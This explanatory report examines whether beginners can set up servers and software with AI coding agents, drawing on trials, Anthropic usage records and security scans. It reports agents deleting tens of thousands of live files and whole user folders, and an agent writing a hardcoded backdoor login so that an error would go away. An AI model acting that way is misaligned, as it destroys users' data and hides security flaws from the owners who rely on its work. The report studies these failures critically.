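A person who understands little of a result may still be fine if it works, but in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), it often didn't. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science assessment from the company's hiring process. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

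The assignment was to predict which employees would leave, but participants were told in the instructions that the dataset didn't record who had left. They therefore had to build a stand-in for leaving, and the agent's default method was circular, a mistake data scientists call label leakage. For example, the agent might label people with few meetings as leavers and then train a model to predict leaving from the number of meetings. Such a model looks about 90% accurate because it has recovered the agent's own rule, but it provides no information about who will resign.

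Fifteen people got as far as a trained model, and 11 of those models had the leak. None of the 11 people noticed.

The 12 novices, who rated their data-science experience lower, turned in more complete work than the eight experts. But when Ma and colleagues asked how the model worked, novices scored 22% on average and experts 51%. One designer used only two prompts, pasting the whole assignment into the agent and then asking whether the result met all the requirements. The report was complete, but the designer could explain none of it. Another designer spent the session asking the agent questions and built almost nothing.

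People who did more of the work themselves tended to finish less of it (a correlation of −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) but understand it better (0.73). The time limit may explain some of this. The company normally gave applicants several days for the assessment, and an expert with time to both explore the data and finish the report might not have faced the same trade-off.

Ma and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with better understanding scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be chance in a group this small. Expertise offered little protection against the leak, which got past four of the six experts who built a model and seven of the nine novices. The researchers describe their findings as material for hypotheses. The individual sessions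 are more persuasive than the averages because they show in detail how a polished report can hide a basic error from the person responsible for it.

The usual ways of catching the error did not work. One participant had several agents criticise one another's work, and they all missed it. Two of the designers read every line of the agent's replies and still ended with low validity scores. In a separate exercise without AI, 20 participants reviewed a finished analysis, and none noticed that its written conclusion did not fit its near-zero correlations.

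Confidence was also a poor guide to results. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results at the end, but their results were no better. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys. For example, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that non-developers, novices and professionals described similar experiences of building software by prompt, but people who are similarly satisfied may produce very different work.

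### Gains among trained staff

The best-designed trial on anything close to a system task involved people who already did that work. Identity administrators decide who can sign in to an organisation's computers and under what conditions, and a mistake can let intruders in or lock legitimate users out. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) recruited 162 of these administrators through a freelance marketplace. They randomly assigned 79 to receive suggestions from Microsoft's agent for managing sign-in rules and 83 to work without it. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools.

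| Task (maximum score 1) | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping rules | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing security rules | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 |

Microsoft's headline figures are a 48% gain in accuracy, with administrators going from 45% of the available marks to 67%, and 43% less time for the same accuracy. The gain on missing security rules was 204%, but that figure is so large because the starting score was very low, and the agent's users still did poorly on that task.

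All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the trial's four tasks are the ones the agent was built to do. A trial with tasks chosen by someone else might well show a smaller gain. But the comparison group could use other AI tools, which would tend to shrink the measured gain. The trial also assigned participants at random, a strength most studies of beginners lack. I would trust the direction of the result and treat its size as an upper estimate for similar work.

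The trial's results cannot be generalized to beginners. Of the 162 administrators, 129 had more than three years' experience and only five had less than one. By chance, all five were assigned to the group with the agent, so there were no equally inexperienced people to compare them with. Participants also had read-only access and wrote down the changes they would make, so the trial did not test whether they would notice a change going wrong on a live system.

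Among professional programmers, AI assistants tend to help those who know least about the job the most. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* summarises three randomised field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant, and the less experienced gained most. Experienced developers working on code they knew well were about 19% slower with the tools of early 2025. A follow-up in 2026 suggested that newer tools may speed them up, but it did not produce a reliable figure.

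Setting things up remained hard even for developers with AI. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave 76 developers 25 minutes for a set of programming tasks, and only 10 got everything right. All 10 were among the 62 who had AI help, but there is about an 11% chance of that happening if AI made no difference to full success. The developers did worse on the Java task than on the Python task. The Java task involved preparing the software environment and several database steps, which are the part of the study most like configuring a server.

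### Where are the true beginners?

Few controlled studies test true beginners using AI to set up a server, a home-automation system or a microcontroller, and none of the studies above does. Englhardt's participants wired up physical devices, but they were engineers and computer scientists. Ma's designers were new to data science, but they worked at a technology company and did no server work.

The wider literature offers little more. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of work on building software by prompt, found that 78% of the sources it examined on the question address novices or non-programmers. But the review recorded only each source's audience and did not compare novices with experts. It also found too little evidence to tell which tasks suit this way of working. *PCEval* (2026) uses the sort of Arduino project that schools teach, but it tests how well models do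 the projects, not how well pupils do them with a model.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with a background in educational management and no experience of software development who built an app for organising school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's AI Studio produce the app, tested it and got the bugs fixed. The paper presents this as proof that almost anybody can do the same, but one success can't prove that, because failed attempts are seldom written up as case studies. She had also completed an online AI course and made more than 20 other projects during it, so although she still wasn't a programmer, she was no longer a beginner by the time she finished the app.

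Better trials would cost money but are clearly possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, with or without AI models. A trial with home servers would need only some old computers and observers. Records of real sessions, such as Anthropic's, can't replace such a trial because they have no comparison group of similar people working without the agent.

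The few existing trials also become outdated quickly. Balepur's students used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025 that was well behind the best agents by the time the results came out in July 2026. A current agent would probably raise beginners' completion rate, but it is much less clear that it would improve their understanding, since a more capable agent leaves the user with less to do.

### Does finishing a task mean having gained the ability?

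A beginner who gets a photo server running with an agent has, in one sense, gained an ability, because they couldn't have done it before. Uplift measures this gain. Most people who want a photo server don't want to learn how to build one, and they can keep using the agent. A test that takes the agent away, as Balepur's extension task largely did, measures a skill they may never need.

That objection weakens the studies of code comprehension as evidence about consumers. The students who could not recognise their own code might have added the reset button in a minute with the agent still there, but nobody in that study had the chance to try. The comprehension results matter more for people who need to work during an outage, explain the system to someone else, or do the job later without paying for an agent. Englhardt's participants were split on whether they had learned anything. One said of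 the finished device, "It's something that ChatGPT did for me", while another felt that handing over the tedious parts left more room to understand the rest.

Ma's results are a bigger problem for the inference, because those participants had the agent throughout the main task and could have asked it at any time whether the model was circular. Most didn't know to ask this, and a general request to check the work didn't fix the error. More access to the same agent would not have helped them unless it pointed out the problem unprompted.

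Four of the six experienced participants also missed the leak, so missing it is hardly a sign of being a beginner. The difficulty may lie in checking any work that someone or something else has done. But the only two participants who noticed or avoided the leak were experienced data scientists, though the group was small.

So the inference is safest where failure is obvious and does little harm, and least safe where a bad result looks like a good one. A beginner could see whether the radio sensor had delivered its readings to the second board. On the family's photo server, it is easy to confirm that pictures appear on a phone, but a nightly backup job that copies an empty folder looks the same as a working one until the main disk fails. A trial that ended after an hour and checked only the phones would count that household as a success.

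## What do usage records show about non-programmers?

People outside software jobs who use Claude Code succeed almost as often as programmers, but people who are new to the task they bring succeed only about half as often as those who know it well. Both results come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Because these people were working on their own problems rather than tasks written by researchers, the records are closer to real life than the trials are, though only for people who had already decided to use the tool.

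### How a model rated 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcript of each session and answer set questions about it. They did not read the conversations themselves and looked only at totals over many users.

Writing, fixing and testing code, together with directing other agents, made up about 56% of sessions. The category closest to running a home server, "operating software", made up 17%, or roughly 68,000 sessions. It covers deploying, configuring, running and monitoring systems.

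The model also inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, documents mentioned and vocabulary, and assigned it to one of the 23 broad groups in the US government's list of occupations. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a lawyer. The model assigned an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

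The model separately rated the user's expertise in the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant with no Python experience who can spell out the rules that a script for reconciling accounts has to follow, and who notices when the script mishandles an unusual month-end case.

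Success was harder to rate, because Anthropic could not see what happened after a session or ask the user about it. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. The model rated each remaining session as a success, partial success or failure, then checked for evidence such as passing tests, commits (saved batches of code changes) that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model rated it a success and found at least one concrete piece of evidence.

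| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software workers, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert users, all sessions | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Novices, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 60% |
| Experts, sessions that hit trouble | 15% | about 80% |

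As success rates, the verified figures are surely far too low, because they would mean that software workers failed in two-thirds of their sessions. The partial figures are probably too high, since they would include a photo server that ran but that no phone could reach.

### Why a non-programmer may not be a novice

Success rates differ by about five points between occupations and by 13 to 18 points between novices and experienced users. The table's occupation figures cover only sessions that produced code, but the gap is no larger across all sessions, where software workers reached verified success about 30% of the time and everyone else about 26%.

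These results are consistent if most people outside software already knew the task they brought to Claude. If novices succeed 15% of the time and all other users succeed at the top rate of 33%, an average of 26% means that at most about four in ten sessions came from novices. This limit is rough because Anthropic adjusted the expertise figures for the type and value of the work, but it shows that the typical non-programmer in the data was not a novice. Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code.

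That conclusion is convincing for the accountant, who knows what correct accounts look like and can reject a script that gets them wrong. It is much less convincing for system tasks, where the expertise needed is usually technical. A lawyer setting up the family photo server knows which photos matter and who should see them, but the likely problems are with addresses, permissions and backups. The lawyer is a novice at that task, so the 15% figure is a closer guide than the 29%.

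Some embedded tasks are easier for non-programmers because they can recognize a wrong result. For example, a grower who wants a frost alarm knows roughly how cold a greenhouse should be at 5 a.m. and would not believe a sensor that reported 85 °C.

The method of inferring occupation also over-represents people working in their own field. The model could identify a lawyer from legal filings in a folder, but if the same lawyer were working on a home server, it would find few such clues and would probably leave the session among the 30% without an occupation. The 29% success rate for people outside software therefore mostly describes people doing technical work on their own professional material.

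Some of those people also know how to code. A physicist who has written analysis scripts for 20 years, for example, counts as a scientist. The US list of occupations puts managers of computing departments under management, the group with the highest verified success rate, slightly above software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to tell it when they are satisfied. Some may also be former programmers.

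### What happens when a session goes wrong

Anthropic counted a session as troubled when its transcript showed strong evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Experts reached verified success in 15% of these sessions and novices in 4%, but 60% of novices' troubled sessions ended in at least partial success.

Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if the model judged it a failure and neither the user nor the agent had written any code. Setting up a server can consist almost entirely of commands, so someone who spent an evening trying to get a home router to accept outside connections could count as having abandoned the job. This should not create the gap between novices and others, because Anthropic compared sessions within the same kind of work,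 but it makes 19% a poor estimate of how many novices give up.

Experts got stuck less often and on harder problems, with the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubling from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Anthropic says this may partly explain why experts recovered more often. It seems more likely to hide some of the gap, since experts should do even better on easier problems. But novices who get stuck on routine jobs may be the weakest novices, which would make the gap look larger.

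### Who makes the decisions

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and recorded whether the user or Claude made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four user prompts, and Claude took around 10 actions after each one.

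A novice's prompt led to only about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. This is surprising, because novices might be expected to leave every decision to Claude, and Claude took the most actions per prompt (about 16) in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions. Perhaps novices ask for smaller things, or ask questions instead of giving instructions.

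Much of the difference comes from the work itself. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 13% more output per prompt. Over four steps, that comes to about 1.6 times as much output, compared with more than five times in the raw figures.

A count of decisions includes only those that the user or Claude made. If neither mentions backups, the transcript contains no decision about them, and the household ends up without any. A user credited with 70% of the planning may therefore have planned very little of what the job needed.

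### Trends over the seven months

The share of sessions spent operating software rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. Over the same period, the combined share for data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic estimated what each task would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and by that measure the average value of a software-operating task rose by about a third.

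The growth in operating software is weak evidence that ordinary people had started to configure servers. Anthropic's main report does not divide that growth by occupation, and professional engineers who had learned to trust the agent with deployments could account for most of it. Among occupations outside software, usage grew fastest in management, sales and legal jobs, but that growth covers every kind of work, not just operating software.

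The main report also gives no separate success rate for operating software. The only clue is indirect. For software workers and others alike, verified success was three or four points lower across all sessions than in sessions that produced code, so sessions without code must have scored lower on this measure. They may have been less successful, or they may just have left fewer commits and tests as evidence of success.

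Software workers and others both improved over the period, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. The gap should have shrunk if better agents were making a coding background irrelevant, but the people in each group were also changing. Later users of a tool tend to be less technical than early enthusiasts, and a steady gap among less technical people would mean that the agents had become easier to use. The published averages cannot separate these effects. They also stop in April 2026, before the large gains on command-line benchmarks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, so today's absolute success rates are probably higher for everyone.

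### Can the ratings be trusted?

The most serious weakness is that the same model rates both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, because the model treats what people ask Claude to check as a sign of expertise. If the tests pass, the session also counts as a verified success. This overlap could account for a substantial share of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much. The model may also rate users as less expert because their sessions ended badly.

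By the looser measure, which does not require tests or commits, novices failed outright in 23% of sessions and more experienced users in 8–9%. The gap therefore does not come only from missing tests or commits, though this measure still relies on one model's rating of a conversation.

Novices doing system tasks are especially likely to leave no record that they succeeded. A family that gets its photo server running has no test suite and no reason to make a commit. Unless someone tells the agent that the server works, the session can be counted at best as an unverified success. The records can also overstate success, since a family may confirm that the server works when its backups do not.

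Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against the program's automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This supports the labels for kinds of work but does little to support the ratings of expertise and success, which have no such log. For the classifiers in general, Anthropic reports only that they agreed with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions". It says many sessions are too long and complex for human ratings to be conclusive.

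The study also leaves out a lot of use, because Anthropic excluded sessions in other companies' code editors and all automatic runs, in which a script starts the agent and nobody talks to it. This probably removes more professional work than amateur work. If engineers have moved their routine jobs into scripts, only their harder sessions remain in the study, which would make non-programmers look closer to engineers than they are.

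Beginners are missing from the sample for a different reason. Many still copy commands from an ordinary chat window, and a separate report on such chats, Anthropic (2026), found that tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. A lawyer who has installed Claude Code is also likely to be more at ease with computers than most lawyers, so the sample probably overrepresents non-programmers with some technical skill.

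Anthropic sells the product it studied and used one of its own models to do the rating. The company benefits from the claim that people in any job can succeed with Claude Code, so that finding deserves more suspicion than the less flattering one about novices.

### An independent set of sessions

The nearest thing to an outside check is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University. It collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs such sessions. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. An AI model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Human annotators also rated 100 sessions, and gave 88 of them an average of 50 or more. Models and people therefore reach similar totals when they read transcripts, but neither can see a problem that the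 transcript doesn't show, such as a dead backup disk.

The researchers acknowledge that their data may be missing sessions that users abandoned, because the tool publishes a log only when the user commits some work. The average score was 73.2. If 30% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero, the true average would be 51.2. Anthropic's own records should have less of this problem, because they do not depend on the user saving anything.

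SWE-chat cannot be used to test the finding about occupations because nearly all its users are software developers. It classifies users by behaviour, and the most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects details. Expert nitpickers were also the largest group, at 36.7%, in the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code. People who let an agent write all their code may still know what they want from it, which is a reason not to treat hands-off use as a sign of inexperience.

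Some of SWE-chat's measures do not depend on anyone's reading of the conversation. Baumann and colleagues ran a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, which can find them even in sessions that the user, the agent and the rating model all considered a success. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits written almost wholly by agents, 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The comparison is imperfect because people may give agents different kinds of projects from those they write themselves.

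### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has data on far more users of its own agent, Codex, but has published nothing comparable on who succeeds. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model made these estimates from what people asked for, so they don't measure whether Codex did the work well.

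The paper's "non-developers" are also a different group from Anthropic's. Johnston and colleagues classified users by the requests they sent most often over 30 days, so an engineer who mostly uses Codex to draft memos counts as a non-developer. Anthropic's lawyer would count as a developer if most of the lawyer's requests were for scripts. So would a retired teacher who used Codex mainly to run a home server, because the paper classifies server administration as a developer role. The 137-fold growth in individual non-developer users since August 2025, which OpenAI's announcement features, therefore leaves out many of the non-programmers most relevant to this report.

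Johnston and colleagues checked their labels against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees, and more than 90% of both engineers and sales staff were placed in the expected group. This check covered people whose requests match their jobs, so it gives little idea of how well the labels work for people who make requests outside their jobs.

OpenAI reports that its non-technical staff regularly use Codex for coding and other technical tasks. But these staff have unlimited use of the tool, receive training and work alongside the people who build it, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the company is not typical. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the result. The same is true of Anthropic's study, but Anthropic at least tried to measure whether people got what they wanted.

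## Which skills must the user still supply?

People who use agents no longer need to know commands or file formats, but they still have to check whether the result is safe, which beginners are least equipped to do. A system task has five parts: stating the goal, granting access, diagnosing faults, verifying the result and maintaining the system afterwards. Agents have taken over a different share of each, roughly as follows for the family photo server.

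| Part | What the agent does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Turns a plain request into settings | Decides who may see the photos, and from where |
| Granting access | Works on any machine it can log in to | Plugs things in, hands over passwords, keeps the tax records out of reach |
| Diagnosing faults | Reads errors and tries repairs | Notices faults that print no error |
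| Verifying the result | Runs the checks it thinks of | Knows what else needs checking |
| Maintaining the system | Installs updates on request | Remembers to ask, for years |

### Three projects by hobbyists

*Claude Code Off the Laptop*, an undated blog post online by March 2026, describes turning an old Windows gaming PC into a home server. The writer switched on remote login in Windows, gave Claude Code the PC's network address and let it shrink the space Windows used to make room for Linux. An agent can't log in to a machine that is starting from a USB stick, so the writer changed the start-up settings, plugged in the stick and went through the Linux installer by hand, following the agent's instructions. Claude Code then set up networking, security and software. The writer estimates that the whole job took under 20 minutes, but had installed Linux alongside Windows many times before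 and recommends the method to hobbyists who have at least half-finished such a project.

Raspberry Pi, the company that makes the small computer of the same name, published a similar account in early 2026. A writer from its workshop built a wedding photo booth through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct in chat messages. The writer prepared two of the computers, attached a camera to one, added a private network service, entered a key for OpenAI's models and gave OpenClaw the login details. After that the writer made requests in plain English, such as changing a font, and the booth was ready in a couple of hours. The writer reports using no Bash or Python commands, although installing OpenClaw takes one typed command. The writer had also built two photo booths before, the first in Python and the second with code pasted from ChatGPT.

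*Syncing my AI coding assistant across machines* (Popov, June 2026) describes using Claude Code to keep two Macs in sync through a storage device at home. Popov had never heard of some of the programs the agent suggested, but already used version control and scanned code for leaked passwords, and had set up a firewall on the device years earlier.

All three people would count as tinkerers in the photo-server example, and their accounts show who did what, not how often such projects succeed.

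### Stating the goal

An agent fills the gaps in a vague request with its own choices, which is convenient for picking a font but risky for deciding who can open the photos. Popov blamed the project's long delay on deciding what the system should do, since the set-up itself took an afternoon. Henry Clifford, who runs a home-technology company and is not a developer, wrote in 2026 that Claude Code had built him three business tools over a few weekends, after his earlier attempts on other platforms had mostly stalled at 80% complete. One tool sends sales messages in a format he had used by hand for years, so he could specify it exactly.

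Learning to write detailed technical requests may not help users get secure applications from an agent. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found that such requests made security worse. The researchers took 70 security flaws from real applications written by agents, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and gave an agent the same job again. They repeated this three times under each of eight conditions. The flaw came back in 25.7% of runs with a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, and in 45.7% with detailed technical instructions.

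Adding to the short request that the code should be ready for production cut the figure to 11.0%. Anybody can type that phrase, but a beginner may need to be told that it helps. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that detailed instructions made the agent follow the request literally and left less room for its own judgement about security. If that is right, a beginner who copies technical wording from a forum may do worse than one who explains what the system is for. The experiment tested only one wording of each kind of request on one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents.

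### Granting access

Agents need a person to connect cables, create accounts and provide passwords. These steps take little skill, but deciding how much access to give the agent takes more. For example, a beginner who gives an agent the administrator password for a photo server also gives it access to any tax records stored there.

Raspberry Pi recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device, because on a main computer it gets deep access to files and websites. A reader commented on the article that the agent could still do damage across the home network. The reader has a point, since a separate computer protects the files on the laptop but not necessarily a shared folder or a router that still has its factory password. Clifford, whose work involves connecting devices in people's homes, would not run OpenClaw outside a lab isolated from other networks. Few households could build such a lab,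 and an agent confined to one could not do many of the errands people want it to do.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists seven main risks for people such as students and office workers, including financial damage from their own mistakes or wrong settings. It also cites security audits that found agents often start with exposed management pages and more system privileges than ordinary programs. A new user therefore has to reduce the agent's access on the first day, before learning what it needs.

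### Diagnosing faults

Agents do best with faults that print an error message. The home-server writer had little to diagnose during the set-up, but Docker, a program that runs each service in its own container, later filled the disk because the writer had never set it to clear out old files. The writer had to reset Docker by hand.

Some repairs clear an error by removing a protection. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws they collected to such fixes, and rated 77% of those as high or critical in severity. In one application, the login service kept returning an error, so the agent wrote a fixed username and password into the code as a second way to log in. The error went away and the owner could log in. When the researchers replayed jobs of this type, the flaw came back in 13 of 27 runs, the highest rate for any type of flaw under the short request.

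A household could have the same problem if it told the agent that Grandma's tablet can't open the photos. The agent could fix that by removing the password, and to the family this would look the same as a proper repair.

### Why an exposed server looks like a working one

A program on a server can accept connections from its own machine only, or from every network the machine belongs to. The choice often depends on a single address in a settings file, with 127.0.0.1 keeping the program private and 0.0.0.0 opening it to every network. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) studies Ollama, a popular program for running AI models at home that has no built-in password, and describes how people move from the private address to the open one without meaning to. The ordinary installation uses the private address, but the official Docker version uses the open one, and online tutorials routinely tell people to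 switch to it so that another device can connect.

Once a phone on the home network can connect, the job looks finished. The router usually still blocks strangers, but if the family later asks to see the photos on holiday, the agent may open a path through the router. The photos then load for the family, but they may also load for anyone else who finds the address, and nothing on the family's screens would look different.

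Popov's storage box shows how easily a careful owner can wrongly believe a system is secure. It had two-factor login, automatic blocking of repeated password guesses and a firewall whose last rule refused all other traffic. But when somebody finally tested it from outside the house, the file-syncing program's administration page was reachable from anywhere on the internet. One earlier firewall rule admitted all traffic from several countries, and another, which the program's installer had created automatically, opened the page to everyone.

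Claude Code alerted Popov to the problem while helping with something else. Popov moved the devices onto a private network and tested again from outside, and the pages no longer loaded. That second test makes the repair believable. Popov admits to not fully understanding the new setup and is wary of calling it safe just because the agent did.

A beginner could do part of this test by turning off a phone's Wi-Fi and opening the server's address in a private browser window. This would reveal a photo page that has no password, but not a page the beginner didn't know existed, which was Popov's problem. Similarly, an easy check misses firmware that compiles and then fails.

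### Flaws in software that agents wrote

The flaws that Deng and colleagues replayed came from the best measurement so far of how often this happens. Its researchers started with public code projects that carried traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a website that builds apps from plain-language requests. They kept 9,041 in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the later changes and lines of code. Of these, 984 were web applications live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 at random, had AI auditors search the code, and had two people with security expertise confirm each suspected flaw.

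Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had confirmed flaws, with a median of six per affected application. Two-thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. In 64% of the applications, people could reach data or functions that should have been closed to them.

More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a rule that the user had not stated and that had no visible effect, such as the rule that passwords should be scrambled before they are stored. One live application's login page looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. The code included a note to add the check later. An owner who always logged in with the right password could fail to discover that a wrong one also worked.

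The study has no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show that agents write worse code than a hurried amateur would. The researchers also selected projects by how much of the code AI had written, without knowing how skilled the owners were, and some owners were surely professionals. The 91% is a rate for software that people left almost entirely to agents. The rate for beginners could be higher, since professionals are more likely to spot a flaw before publishing.

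Figures from security companies are harder to interpret. In 2026, Red Access scanned more than 380,000 web pages and apps on Lovable and similar platforms. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* reports that 5,000 were business apps and that 40% of those exposed sensitive data to anyone with a browser. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security. If so, the 40% is a share of only the worst cases. Either way, about 2,000 apps exposed data, or roughly 0.5% of everything scanned. These leaks matter to the people whose medical or financial records were exposed, but they don't show that 40% of such apps leak.

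Lovable replied that it provides the tools for building securely, but that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". That rule is reasonable for professional software but awkward for a product that people buy because they can't judge a configuration themselves.

### Personal agents open to the internet

OpenClaw gives a second measurement, because anyone scanning the internet can recognise its control panel. By default, the panel accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by the internet-scanning company Censys. The counts below are all from 2026.

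| Date | Source of the count | Exposed OpenClaw panels |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys | 2 |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | more than 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 |

The first and last of these figures come from Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), which notes that the panel had been available for only six days at the time of the first. The February figure comes from Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), which describes it as a sharp jump from counts published earlier the same day. New users can't account for most of a jump that fast, so the counting method must have changed or the new count must have included agents that earlier counts had missed.

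CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) concludes from the February and March figures that exposure fell by about 53% as owners tightened their settings. Some owners surely did, but Censys's own count a week later was higher again, so much of the apparent fall may come from comparing counts that two companies made with different methods. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a second-hand figure of 500,000 for late March, about eight times the Censys-based count for the same period. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reports a later Censys figure of more than 54,000. The Censys series is the most consistent, and it puts exposure in the tens of thousands through spring and summer.

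Most of the exposed panels Censys saw in January still required an access token, and Sabin notes that the later findings do not establish whether attackers could get in. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, SecurityScorecard counted more than 12,000 of 28,663 addresses as open to a complete takeover in February, but the company sells security ratings, so the number deserves some caution.

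The scans also can't identify beginners. In the March data, about half of the exposed copies were on servers rented from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A rented server usually has a public address from the moment it starts, with no home router in front of it. The owners could be developers running an experiment or people following a video tutorial. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to wrong Docker settings, cloud hosting and deliberate choice, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers that supply tools to agents, attributes their exposure to the convenience of one-line installation, which doesn't warn users that others may be able to run commands on the machine.

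### Keeping it running

A photo server that was safe in March can be unsafe in April, even if nobody has changed it, because researchers find flaws in the programs it runs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, an average of six a day. The total is partly due to how many researchers were examining a newly famous program. The owner still had to install the updates, and the agent would have behaved the same without them. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a classification of reported OpenClaw weaknesses, faulty control over who can access what accounts for 35% and information leaks for another 18%, and users can't see most of these faults.

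Owners of other popular tools are behind on updates too. Help Net Security reports that 76% of the exposed servers that disclosed their version of n8n, a program for connecting AI agents to other services, were running one with at least one critical flaw. Professionals don't necessarily do better. Exposed servers running Jenkins, a long-established tool for software teams, moved to newer versions at a rate of only 5–9% a month.

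An agent could check for updates on a schedule, and anyone who thinks to ask can set that up. Popov also had a good idea for noticing silent failures, which was to get an alert only when a machine hadn't synced for more than a day or two. An alert on every disconnection would have gone off whenever the laptop closed, and Popov would soon have ignored it. For a family's backups, an alert like this would catch a job that had stopped, but not one that kept copying an empty folder, so someone still has to restore a few photos from the backup now and then and look at them.

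### When the agent destroys the files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair a collection of analysis software and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the eleventh, in which the agent cleared out an old test folder. The folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored project history, so the version-control program could still list thousands of filenames but could not restore their contents. The developer had no copy on another machine.

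People who don't work in software can also lose files this way. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026) reports that the professor lost a year of lecture notes as well. Few people would expect to need a precaution before having an agent renumber pages.

Another developer lost a whole user folder in August 2026 while Anthropic's Opus 5 was making a routine backup. The agent mistook the folder for a temporary copy and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

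Nobody has published a rate for such accidents. Newspapers pick the spectacular ones, and TechRadar itself calls the deletion of entire archives uncommon. In these cases, the agent's instructions and its user's experience were not enough to prevent the accident, and two of the three victims were programmers.

### How far can the tools do this work for the user?

Beginners arguably shouldn't need these skills. Good defaults could keep the server private, a sandbox (a closed-off space the agent can't leave) could contain mistakes, backups could undo them, and agents could check their own work. Each of these helps, and there is now some evidence of how much.

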